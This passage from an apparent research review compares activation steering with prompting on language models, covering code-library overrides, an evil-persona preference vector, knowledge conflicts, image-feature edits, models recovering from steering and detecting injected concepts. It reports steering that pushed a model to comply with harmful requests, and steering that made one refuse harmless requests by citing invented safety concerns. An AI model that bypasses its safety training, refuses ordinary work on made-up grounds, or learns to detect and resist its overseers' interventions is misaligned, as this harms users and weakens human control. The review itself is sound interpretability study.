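These figures come from adding the feature's direction. Clamping the feature made more answers mention the tower without making the text less fluent. AxBench found the reverse on Gemma models, and the reason for the difference is unsettled. One possible explanation, offered in the replication, is that other features may suppress the concept in response to steering, and that clamping prevents this. Penalising repeated words also made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once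 barely helped. Prompting still worked better after all these changes.

### Which behaviours steer well

Most AxBench concepts are topics or kinds of wording. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, asked instead whether some kinds of behaviour are easier to steer than others. They built difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviours at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed each behaviour. These are the averages they give for four of their five groups, against prompting the same model:

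| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's general dispositions but can't supply the facts that a role requires. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model use information about her from its training, whereas a single vector added at every step may only make it sound vaguely scientific. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, and another layer might work better for public figures.

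The table's results in favour of steering are less secure than those against it. Averaged over all behaviours, steered responses scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted responses. A model that expresses extraversion in every answer can get a high trait score even if its answers are useless. The paper's search over steering strengths also ranks the behaviours differently, with persona types and formatting habits reaching the highest peak scores and personality traits peaking lower. Public figures did worst in both the table and the search, so that finding is firmer than the claim that steering matches prompting on personality.

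Steering controlled formatting inconsistently. It could produce double spacing but did worse than prompting at writing in capital letters. The distance between a vector's positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well it steered (r = −0.045), so the researchers could not use it to predict success.

### Comparing methods at equal coherence

Increasing the steering strength usually makes the text show more of the trait but lowers its quality, at least until the text becomes incoherent. Which of two methods looks better can therefore depend on the strength chosen for each. To account for this, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, adjusted the strength of every method until a judge gave each method's responses the same average coherence, then compared how strongly the responses showed the trait.

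They did this at two levels, a coherence of 80 out of 100 and the higher coherence that prompting achieved. The traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, show how much the level matters:

| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Vector trained on responses, one layer | 69.5 | 51.8 |
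| Token-specific steering, all layers | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 71.6 |

Difference in means scores higher than prompting, 74.8 to 71.6, if a coherence of 80 is acceptable. When both methods have to write equally coherent text, difference in means gets less than half of prompting's score and drops from first to second of the two single-layer vectors. The comparison of 90.8 against 87.9 for personality traits in Bas and Novak is misleading in the same way, with a much larger gap in coherence.

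The third row shows a method Heyman and Vandeputte developed by studying how a prompt changes activations. They took responses written under a prompt that asked for a trait, ran the same text through the model without that prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and points where the response could continue in different ways, and close to zero at many others. Ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token, which may be why it damages the text.

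Their method learns how hard to push at each token:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are learned parameters that set the steering strength based on the current activation h. If w·h + b is negative, the method does not steer that token. In the best version, training adjusts these parameters at every layer to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the prompt would have produced.

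At equal coherence, this version beat prompting on all three models tested, by about one point on two Llama models and by 12 points on Qwen. It also beat the published prompting scores on two AxBench sets, 0.871 to 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the 9B model, though the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the user's request. Much of the progress seems to come from steering at every layer, since a constant push trained the same way scored 0.903 on the 9B set at one layer and 1.053 at all layers.

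The advantage didn't extend to all kinds of request. On formatting instructions, prompting beat every steering method on two of four models, including Gemma-2-9B, where it got 85.7% compliance, compared with 71.9% for the best steering method. Some of these instructions include a number, such as a request for two sections, and a single steering direction for "sections" can't specify how many. Combining prompting and steering worked better than either alone. On Gemma-2-9B, a prompt plus token-specific steering at one layer raised compliance to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence.

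### Why the ranking may not hold in a conflict

In all these comparisons the user doesn't object to the concept, so steering can do worse than prompting here and still be harder for a user to cancel. Suppose a system prompt gets the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in 90 of 100 soup recipes, and steering gets it to do so in 60. If users then tell the model not to mention the bridge, it might drop it from nearly all of the prompted recipes, because it now has two written instructions and the later one is more specific. Steering doesn't depend on the model accepting an instruction, so the bridge might still appear in 40 of the steered recipes.

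A plain ban in the prompt might instead be enough to overcome the mild steering strengths that these scores favour. The token-specific method might also lose to a contrary prompt, because a vector trained to copy a prompt's effects could copy its weakness too. Only tests with contrary prompts can decide this. In one such test, prompting usually suppressed concepts less well than the RePS vectors once users told the model to ignore its system prompt, although it had done better than them in ordinary use.

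## When does a forced feature beat a prompt that asks for something else?

Steering can override an explicit request, and the most direct evidence comes from code generation. Rahman, Guha and Menon asked three open models for one programming language or library while steering them towards a rival. The models often produced the rival, more readily when it was popular than when it was rare.

### Asking for C++ and steering towards Python

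Rahman and colleagues used five pairs:

- Python and C++;
- PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks;
- NumPy and CuPy, which do array arithmetic on ordinary processors and on graphics cards;
- Matplotlib and Seaborn, which draw charts;
- STL, the standard template library of C++, and Boost, a collection of add-ons for C++.

The models were CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama3.1-8B. For four of the pairs, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts for each side and 100 that named neither. For Python and C++, the researchers took 162 programming problems from the MultiPL-E benchmark and made neutral versions by deleting the function signature, which reveals the language.

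A random half of the prompts was used to choose the layer and other settings, which left 50 test prompts per condition, or 81 for Python and C++. With 50 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences may be due to chance.

The researchers chose the layer at which steering produced the most outputs in the target language or library. They describe running this search on neutral prompts, so prompts that asked for something else apparently played no part in it, and steering at another layer might have overridden more of them. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each output matched the target.

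Rahman and colleagues chart the results for contrary requests and describe them in words, without percentages:

| Pair | Steering was most effective | Steering was weaker and less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and TensorFlow | Towards either one | |
| Python and C++ | Towards Python | |
| STL and Boost | Towards STL | Towards Boost |
| NumPy and CuPy | Towards NumPy | Towards CuPy |
| Matplotlib and Seaborn | | Towards Seaborn |

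Steering overrode requests most strongly in Qwen2.5-Coder, which also showed the widest gap between common and rare targets. CodeGemma showed strong effects on several of the major pairs, and Llama followed the same pattern more weakly. CodeGemma was the easiest of the three to steer on neutral prompts, so how well steering works without a conflicting request doesn't reliably predict how many requests it will override.

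Part of the gap between common and rare targets may come from how the experiment counted successes. For neutral prompts, the charts compare steered and unsteered models, but for contrary requests the paper describes only steered runs. Suppose users ask for CuPy 50 times, and the unsteered model writes NumPy in 15 cases because it usually uses NumPy. If the steered model writes NumPy in 40 cases, steering accounts for a net change of only 25. An unsteered model asked for NumPy will rarely write CuPy, so the count for steering towards CuPy would include few cases that would have happened anyway.

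The judge's yes-or-no question also suits three of the pairs poorly, because the judge has to assign code that uses both libraries to one side or the other. Code that uses Seaborn usually imports Matplotlib too, Boost programs normally use parts of STL, and CuPy code often moves arrays to and from NumPy.

Both problems are mostly absent with Python and C++. A model seldom answers a request for C++ in Python by accident, and the two are easy to tell apart. With PyTorch and TensorFlow, steering worked in both directions, so a model's habit of using one of them can't explain the whole result. These two pairs are the best evidence in the study that steering overrode the request.

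The judge checked only which language or library the code used, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully measure correctness or quality. They also varied the steering strength from 1 to 4.5 for CodeGemma on Matplotlib and Seaborn. Stronger steering produced more of the target library, but beyond a moderate range the code became repetitive or incomplete. An incomplete Python program would still count as an override of a prompt that asked for C++.

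The way the researchers built their directions may explain why such a simple edit can defeat a plain request. Their direction v is a difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, with μ₊ averaged over requests for Python and μ₋ over requests for C++. If the engineer adds it at strength 1 to the average C++ prompt, the result is

μ₋ + v = μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋) = μ₊

At that layer, steering moves the average representation of a request for C++ exactly to that of a request for Python. The later layers may then respond much as they would if the user had asked for Python. If so, steering overrides the prompt partly by erasing the original request rather than outweighing it. Individual prompts differ from the average, though, so some trace of that request can survive steering.

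### Making an evil persona choose helpful tasks

A persona description is usually contrary context, but the one in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is so blunt that it comes close to an instruction. It casts Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, as Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering. Constructive tasks disgust him, and he wants nothing to do with a task he can't twist to cause harm.

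They first looked for a direction that tracks which tasks the model prefers. They showed Gemma pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, stories and harmful requests, and recorded which of the two it chose. From these choices they computed a score for each task, so that tasks with higher scores win more often. Then they fitted a formula that predicts the score from the activation h at the end of the task's text:

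score ≈ w·h + b

Here w and b are fitted, and w is the direction they call the preference vector. This stage used no persona prompt.

To steer a choice, they added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23. They set the strength as a fraction of the average length of an activation at that layer, up to 0.06. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. Without a persona, the model chose the steered task about 1% of the time at −0.06 and about 99% of the time at +0.06. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

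The vector kept most of its effect under the Kross prompt. In a second version, the researchers put the persona in an earlier message, to which the model had replied "Understood."

| Steering under the Kross prompt | Lowest share choosing the steered task | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks, persona in the same message | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| Both tasks, persona in an earlier message | 9.9% | 90.1% |
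| One task, persona in the same message | 25.7% | 71.9% |
| One task, persona in an earlier message | 31.4% | 67.6% |

These rates combine pairs of two harmful tasks, pairs of two benign tasks and pairs with one of each. The persona and the steering oppose each other most clearly in mixed pairs when steering favours the benign task. Gilg and colleagues report that steering both tasks in mixed pairs shifted the choice across nearly the full range.

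The combined figures support this. If a third of the pairs were mixed, steering favoured the benign task in a sixth of all trials. Even if every choice that went against the strongest steering (5.9% of all choices) fell in that sixth, the model would still have picked the benign task in about 65% of those trials.

That figure somewhat overstates how often steering overrode the prompt, because the unsteered persona would have chosen some of the benign tasks anyway. Kross's preferences are not simply the reverse of the default assistant's, since the two sets of scores correlate at only −0.15. Gilg and colleagues also chose the maximum strength of 0.06 after seeing the results for these pairs, so the highest rates may be slightly inflated. Still, neither point is enough to explain an effect this large. In a study of the Big Five personality traits, by contrast, the prompt prevailed over the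 steering.

Steering one task had only about half the effect of steering both, which also pushes down the option the persona would have chosen. Rahman and colleagues' directions do something similar, since subtracting μ₋ removes the average trace of the request. An edit seems to have a considerable advantage when it weakens the prompt's choice as well as strengthening the option it targets.

It's less clear that the vector represents a preference. Pushing up the activations of one task might just make that task more noticeable than the other. Gilg and colleagues present evidence that the vector doesn't just increase obedience to the persona prompt, but they don't rule out this explanation. Steering overrides the persona prompt under either explanation.

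### Refusing a harmless request

The same vector can make Gemma refuse a user's explicit request. When Gilg and colleagues applied it to every token at a strength of −0.05, without a persona, the model refused some ordinary requests, citing invented safety concerns. Compliance fell from 100% to 70% on benign requests and from 100% to 35% on sensitive ones. At these strengths, a judge model rated no more than 4% of open-ended answers incoherent.

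The unsteered model complied every time, so these drops of 30% and 65% are also override rates. They are unusually clean figures for this question, though each rests on only 20 trials. Positive steering at +0.05 raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. This didn't override the prompt, because it pushed the model toward the user's request and against its safety training.

With the Kross prompt, positive steering strengthened the persona on open-ended questions. Asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to play a sadist and recommended empathy and learning. When steered at +0.05, it answered in character and praised betrayal and suffering. On questions about the model itself, steering at +0.03 raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9. Without the persona prompt, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every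 steering strength.

So the same direction opposed the persona in some choices between tasks and reinforced it in free conversation. If a direction pushes against a given kind of prompt in one test, an engineer can't assume it will always do so.

The results also come from a single model. Gilg and colleagues tried the method on Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model that uses only some of its internal networks for each token. The vector predicted preferences better in Qwen than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874, but steering moved the share of choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. At strengths of up to 2.0, more than 30 times the maximum used in Gemma, the shift stayed between 5 and 17 points with no clear trend.

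This pilot used ten pairs of tasks and no persona for steering to overcome. The result could reflect the model's size, its design or the way the researchers steered. They could read a preference accurately from the model's activations, but this did not let them control it.

Removing a direction can also have much less effect than pushing along it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations at every token, the model made the same choice on 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Gemma can apparently get the information it needs from other directions, even though a strong push along this one is enough to determine the choice.

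### When the prompt supplies a fact

The prompt may also oppose steering by stating a fact. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) studied conflicts between what a model learned in training and the information in its prompt, using three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The researchers first recorded each model's answer to a question or solution to a programming problem. They then added a contradictory statement to the context, for example that a different city was a country's capital, or that Python had removed a function the model had just used. Steering the model towards its memory works against that statement.

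To build the direction, they subtracted the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts with a conflict. They kept only the part of the difference along a second direction, which a classifier used to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt.

Bae and colleagues measured something close to the override rate. They took the prompts on which the unsteered model did not answer from memory, and counted how many of those answers steering switched to memory:

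| Task | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 6.4% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Olympic gold medallists | 0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Programming problems, HumanEval+ | 31.3% | 31.8% | 26.1% |
| Programming problems, MBPP+ | 0% | 41.2% | 20.0% |

The Olympic result is the firmest in the table. The unsteered models accepted the false medallist between 65% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the wording, so steering had plenty of answers to switch, but it switched almost none of them.

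The rates for code are based on far fewer prompts. The models usually kept using the supposedly removed function even without steering, so steering had little to override. Each steering test used 100 prompts, but judging by the published rates, only about 15 to 25 of them counted for code. The best result, 41.2%, would be 7 prompts out of 17. The 8B model's 20% on world capitals appears to be one prompt out of five.

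Bae and colleagues suggest that steering a model towards its memory works better when that memory is strong. Training data contain a lot of Python and many mentions of capital cities, but little about who won a particular Olympic event. Similarly, steering towards NumPy overrides a contrary request more easily than steering towards CuPy. In both cases, steering seems to work best when it pushes the model towards something it already tends to produce.

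The results table doesn't compare the success rates with those for random directions. In their abstract, Bae and colleagues present 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but in the table it is the success rate itself, for the 8B model when they built the direction from factual questions and used it on code. Without results for a random direction, or for a second unsteered run, it's hard to tell how many of the switches would have happened anyway.

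A small test by Gilg and colleagues is easier to interpret because it includes results without steering and with the same steering applied to an unrelated passage. They wrote nine long prompts in which a routine business request conceals an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. They also wrote a harmless version of each prompt, with an ordinary detail in place of the problem. Without steering, Gemma never raised an ethical concern about the harmless versions.

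When the researchers pushed the preference vector down on the tokens of the ordinary detail, the model reported a problem that wasn't there in 49% of trials. The same push on an unrelated passage of similar length produced such reports in only 2%. Pushing the vector up on the passage with the real problem made the model less likely to mention it. The document contained the relevant facts in both cases, but steering changed how the model interpreted them.

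### Swapping a concept the model has worked out

In the business documents, steering changed how the model judged a passage of the prompt. Steering can also replace an intermediate step that the model has worked out from the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this using a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. To find a word's direction at each layer, the researchers estimate how a small change in an activation affects the chance that the model will say that word, now or later in the text, and average this effect over 1,000 prompts.

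To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how far the activation extends along each concept's direction and exchange the two values. For example, if an activation had a value of 6 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" (invented numbers), the swap would give it 1 for "spider" and 6 for "ant" and leave everything outside those two directions unchanged. The researchers don't have to choose a steering strength, because the new concept takes the old one's value.

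*No Space Like J-Space*, a LessWrong summary of the research, describes the model getting from "spider" to "legs" to "eight". According to the summary, swapping a concept in such a chain changes the final answer. A single swap can also change several related answers. Anthropic explains that once "France" is active in this way, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

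The prompt determines the correct answer in these cases, so a swap that changes the answer does override the prompt. But the prompt only implies the original concept and doesn't forbid the replacement. The swaps therefore conflict with context, as did Templeton and colleagues' clamped addition feature, which made a model treat multiplication as addition. A prompt containing "this is about spiders, not ants" would be a harder test.

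### Naming something that isn't in the picture

Rahman and colleagues steered with differences between average activations, and Gilg and colleagues with a direction fitted to choices. Neither group tested a labelled feature like the one behind Golden Gate Claude. Experiments with vision-language models have tested such features, but in those experiments the feature conflicts with an image. These models convert the image into activations, which a language model processes together with the text prompt.

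Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, trained an SAE on the activations of such a model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, and grouped related features under broader concepts. A group called "vehicle", for example, might contain features for trucks and jeeps. They picked ten groups and 100 photographs for each. Then they either pushed all the features in a group up to insert the concept into the model's output, or pushed them down to suppress it. Four judge models checked whether the concept appeared or disappeared, with these average success rates:

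| What they steered | Concept inserted | Concept suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 0% |
| Random concepts | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| The best single feature | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| The whole group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

Steering the whole group raised the insertion rate by about 60 percentage points, which is strong evidence that labelled features can override what a picture shows. The four judges broadly agreed, with rates between 67.8% and 73.3%. Suppression was much less reliable, succeeding in 40.1% of cases, while random steering removed the concept in 12.4%. One possible reason is that the rest of the scene still suggests the suppressed concept, as plates and chairs suggest a table in a picture of a dining room.

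In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) built features into the image encoder during training, so they didn't need a separate SAE. They named each feature after the words that activated it most. They connected the encoder to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and asked it to name the main subject of each of 50,000 photographs. For each one, they set to zero the features most active for the correct label and raised those most active for a randomly chosen label.

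The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the random one. Qin and colleagues measured this by how similar each answer was in meaning to the two labels. This measure shows the direction of the effect, but not how many answers named the forced object. The researchers also checked for abnormally long answers, as a sign of damage. These became much more common when they raised many features at high strength, so they recommend changing only one or two features at moderate strength.

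In both experiments, the researchers edited the image information before the language model had finished processing it, and Qin and colleagues did so before the model had received any. The model therefore had little chance to compare the forced object with the original picture, and in effect it was given a different picture. A written instruction such as "do not mention a table" reaches the model through the text, which these edits leave unchanged, so its full effect could still counteract the forced feature.

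## When does the prompt win, or the model recover?

The clearest case of a prompt cancelling steering comes from *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025). Frising and Balcells steered Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, between introverted and extraverted answers. The same steering had no visible effect when the system prompt included a description of an extravert.

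### Fitting directions to fictional characters

Frising and Balcells used the Big Five, a psychology framework that scores people on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Its questionnaire has 50 statements, ten per trait. Llama, rather than human participants, answered as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, giving a level of agreement and a short explanation for every statement. The agreement levels gave each character a score on each trait, and the explanations served as a description of the character.

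They then put the descriptions into the system prompt, asked ten everyday questions and recorded the activations at every layer. For each trait, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score. To find the trait's direction, they fitted a formula that predicts the score from the activation, as Gilg and colleagues did for their preference vector. They fitted separate directions to activations from the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt and the average over the answer. As a check, they projected the activations for personality adjectives onto the last-token directions. These directions cleanly separated the adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, so they were good at reading personality.

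### The same steering with and without a description

Frising and Balcells steered by adding the direction at every layer, but only to the final token of the input. They report that strengths above 0.4 or below −0.4 produced gibberish. The limit can't be sharp, because the samples they print at 0.5 and −0.5 are coherent.

They gave the model five extraverted statements, such as "I make friends easily", and five introverted ones, such as "I have little to say", and asked it to pick the five that best fit its persona. Under a bare prompt, changing the steering strength moved the choice from one extreme to the other when the directions were averaged over the prompt. Directions averaged over the answer did this less reliably, and those from the last token never got past a split of about 60 to 40.

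Frising and Balcells then repeated the test with the two better kinds of direction and an extraverted character in the system prompt. The model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength.

Only half of that range involves a conflict, since steering towards extraversion agrees with the description. But steering towards introversion fully controlled the answers under the bare prompt, and here it changed nothing. The result covers one trait and one description. The description is an unusually direct kind of contrary context, because the model has to identify which statements fit its persona, and the system prompt has just described that persona.

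### Why the description may have won

The directions may be weak, even though steering with them produced a complete swing under a bare prompt, because that prompt contained no opposing instruction. Frising and Balcells tested part of this explanation by comparing directions from several sources and by steering at different layers, which made no systematic difference. They suggest that a single direction may not capture a trait that combines many different habits. They also tried directions from singular-value decomposition, which finds where activations vary most without using the trait scores, but these failed to steer the model even under a bare prompt. They didn't try a difference in means between extraverts and introverts.

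The edit may also have been in the wrong place. Steering changed only the final token, so as the model wrote its five choices, attention could still bring in information from the unedited description, which conflicted with the edit. This seems to me the most likely explanation, but the paper doesn't test it, since it never compares editing the final token with editing more of the tokens.

Frising and Balcells favour the view that explicit language about personality takes priority over steering, but a single description isn't enough to establish this. They would need to test weaker descriptions, much as Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of worked examples, and also a description that doesn't mention sociability. If that one cancelled the steering too, the cause would be the added text itself, not its information about the trait.

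On open-ended questions, steering had little visible effect even without a description. Frising and Balcells suggest that a scenario such as calming an unhappy customer may also override steering. But they had no measure of personality in free text and judged by reading the samples, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model can also go off topic under steering and then return to the question. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while amplifying a feature for human body positions throughout its answer. The model began with standing, sitting and lying. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability reasonably well, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law, which is from optics.

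McKenzie and colleagues call this *endogenous steering resistance*. To measure it, they asked 38 how-to questions, on subjects from omelettes to quadratic equations, while steering the model towards SAE features unrelated to the question. They added the feature's direction at one layer for every generated token. For each feature, they looked for the strength at which the model's first attempt would average 30 out of 100 for relevance, which is enough to derail most answers without making the text incoherent.

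A judge model split each response wherever the model explicitly started again and scored every attempt. A response counted as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first, by any amount.

| Model | Responses with a restart | Responses with a restart that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) | 1.2% at most | Under 1% |

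Even in the largest model, more than 96% of steered responses contained no successful restart. McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether the gap between models comes from size, architecture or training. They also steered the 70B model relatively early, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with about 60% for three of the others, so it had more layers left to correct the disturbance. That can't be the whole explanation, because they steered Gemma 2 27B at 48% and it rarely recovered.

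None of the questions tells the model to avoid body positions, so the test shows a model returning to its task. That is more likely to happen by accident than obeying a ban.

### What the controls support

Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials, so steering causes the restarts. The restarts don't depend on SAE features, since steering with directions made from random Wikipedia articles also gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, although from only 278 responses.

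McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features involved in the recovery. They paired the model's answers with the right questions, then shuffled the answers among the questions, and picked out 26 features that responded to the difference. Setting these features to zero during steering cut the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to random features that were equally active raised the recovery rate slightly, to 4.2%.

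With nearly 5,000 responses per condition, the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, but it leaves three quarters of the restarts unexplained. About half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so not all 26 can be off-topic detectors.

The check on 20 new questions is much weaker. The paper describes a 30% to 45% reduction in recoveries, but its table shows the recovery rate falling from 5.0% to 3.8% when all 26 features are removed, a relative drop of about 24%. With about 240 responses per condition, that is a drop from 12 recoveries to 9.

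In the most informative control, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model needs to sense the steering in order to recover. They took the off-topic openings that steering had produced, gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer, and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, with a success rate of about 50%. The steered restart rate is probably too low, because choosing questions with long off-topic openings leaves out those where the model corrected itself early. But the unsteered restarts show that reading its own irrelevant text is sometimes enough to make the model start again.

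It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards, since steering continues to push it off topic. This is partly because relevant text makes further relevant text more likely. In 447 recoveries, the text after the restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When McKenzie and colleagues instead gave the steered model a relevant opening of the same length, its continuation scored 30.4, against 8.7 with no opening. They conclude that recent text accounts for about half of the improvement.

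I put less weight on the other half. The researchers selected 447 cases in which the model had already recovered and compared them with continuations that included failures, so the high score is partly a result of that selection.

"Resistance" therefore describes the model's output during steering, and doesn't imply that the model knows about the steering or has a goal of its own to defend. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model also can't distinguish an attack from a safeguard, and they didn't test steering towards harmful or safety-related behaviour. Their measure also misses recovery without an explicit restart. They tried using a judge to detect gradual recovery, but dropped it after a human check showed that it greatly overcounted such cases.

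A prompt can make recovery more common. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, restarts in the 70B model rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Steering still derailed the first attempts about as badly as before. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on invented self-corrections had a similar effect: the model restarted more often, but its success rate per restart was no higher.

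### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

If a model could detect steering, it might learn to counteract it. Lindsey (2026) introduced the usual test for detection, using Claude models, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Researchers steer the model towards a concept such as bread and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey suggests that some mechanism may react when activations depart from what the context would normally produce. The mechanism may work only along certain directions, since the models detected some concepts more readily than others.

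*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found this ability in Gemma-3-27B, which had not been trained for it. At a moderate steering strength, the model reported an injection in 10.8% of steered trials and no unsteered ones. After the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose to 7.3% of unsteered trials. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore suppress some reports it could otherwise make.

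The wording of the prompt also matters a lot. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied an injection, even though its activations showed clear traces of detection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's reported detections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

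Some apparent detection of injected thoughts is just a tendency to answer yes. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Steering pushed the model towards "yes" equally on both, at all 40 combinations of layer and strength. A low rate of false alarms without steering can't rule out this bias, because steering causes it.

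The evidence against this explanation is stronger for Gemma. If steering worked only by pushing along one "yes" direction, reversing a push that triggers detection should not trigger detection too. For pairs of easily detected concepts, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* steered along the difference between the two concepts and then along its reverse. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection.

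### Detection without resistance

Unlike these tests, *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) measured whether a model that detects steering follows it less. It did so after fine-tuning seven models to report steering and name the concept. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of injections. Afterwards the best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms.

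They then steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer on 150 factual questions. These are the shares of trials in which the model gave that answer, averaged over six strengths:

| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
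| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after the training, though detection itself may not be the cause. At high strengths, the original models often wrote garbled text, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, so they had more chances to give the targeted answer. The training also did damage, with Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics falling from 82.8% to 13.0%.

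The same problem affects the safety test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with 100 harmful requests, both before and after detection training. Without steering, the original model complied with 1% and the trained model with 23%. At the highest steering strength, those rates rose to 19% and 55%. Steering added 18 points in the original model and 32 in the trained one, so detection training clearly didn't protect it.

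These models learned to report steering when asked about it, and the factual questions don't mention it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the report never affects the rest of the answer, and that a model would need training to answer correctly despite the steering. Their result doesn't show whether a model that detects steering without special training, as Gemma-3-27B sometimes does, would resist it.

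### Comparing these tests with the successful overrides

| Study | Model size | Tokens edited | Strength | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | Every token | 1 to 4.5 in one sweep | Written code | Steering often beat the request |
| Gilg and colleagues | 27 billion | The two tasks on offer | Up to 0.06 | Choice of one task | Steering beat most persona choices |
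| Frising and Balcells | 70 billion | Final input token | Up to about 0.4 | Choice of five statements | The description won |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 70 billion | Every generated token | Set for each feature | Written answer | 3.8% recovered |

The strengths are in different units, so 0.4 can't be read as stronger than 0.06. We can compare their effects when nothing opposed the steering, and both personality steering and preference steering moved the choice almost completely. Weak steering under ordinary conditions therefore doesn't explain why only one of them still worked under a persona.

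The type of outcome doesn't explain the difference either, because both studies used forced choices. It does matter for recovery, though, because a model making a forced choice has no room to start again.

Both results against steering come from the same 70B model, so size might explain them. But that model is still susceptible to steering, which derailed most of its first attempts in the recovery experiment.

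The choice of tokens looks more important. Across six personas, Gilg and colleagues moved the share of steered tasks chosen from about 5% to about 95% by steering the tokens of the tasks the model had to choose between. Frising and Balcells did not steer any tokens in the statements or the description. Steering every token of the description, with the same model and directions, would show whether that difference decided the outcome.

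## What decides which side wins?

The choice of tokens can't be the only factor, because the studies also differ in their models, layers, directions and prompts. Bigelow and colleagues give the most precise account so far of how a prompt and steering combine. They add the effects of the two, and use the sum to predict how many examples in a prompt will cancel a given amount of steering.

### One sum for the prompt and the steering

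The sum is in log odds. An answer with probability p has log odds of ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, about 88% has log odds of +2, and about 2% has log odds of −4.

Suppose a model could answer questions in its usual way or as a psychopath would. Call the psychopathic persona c and its absence c′. After a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

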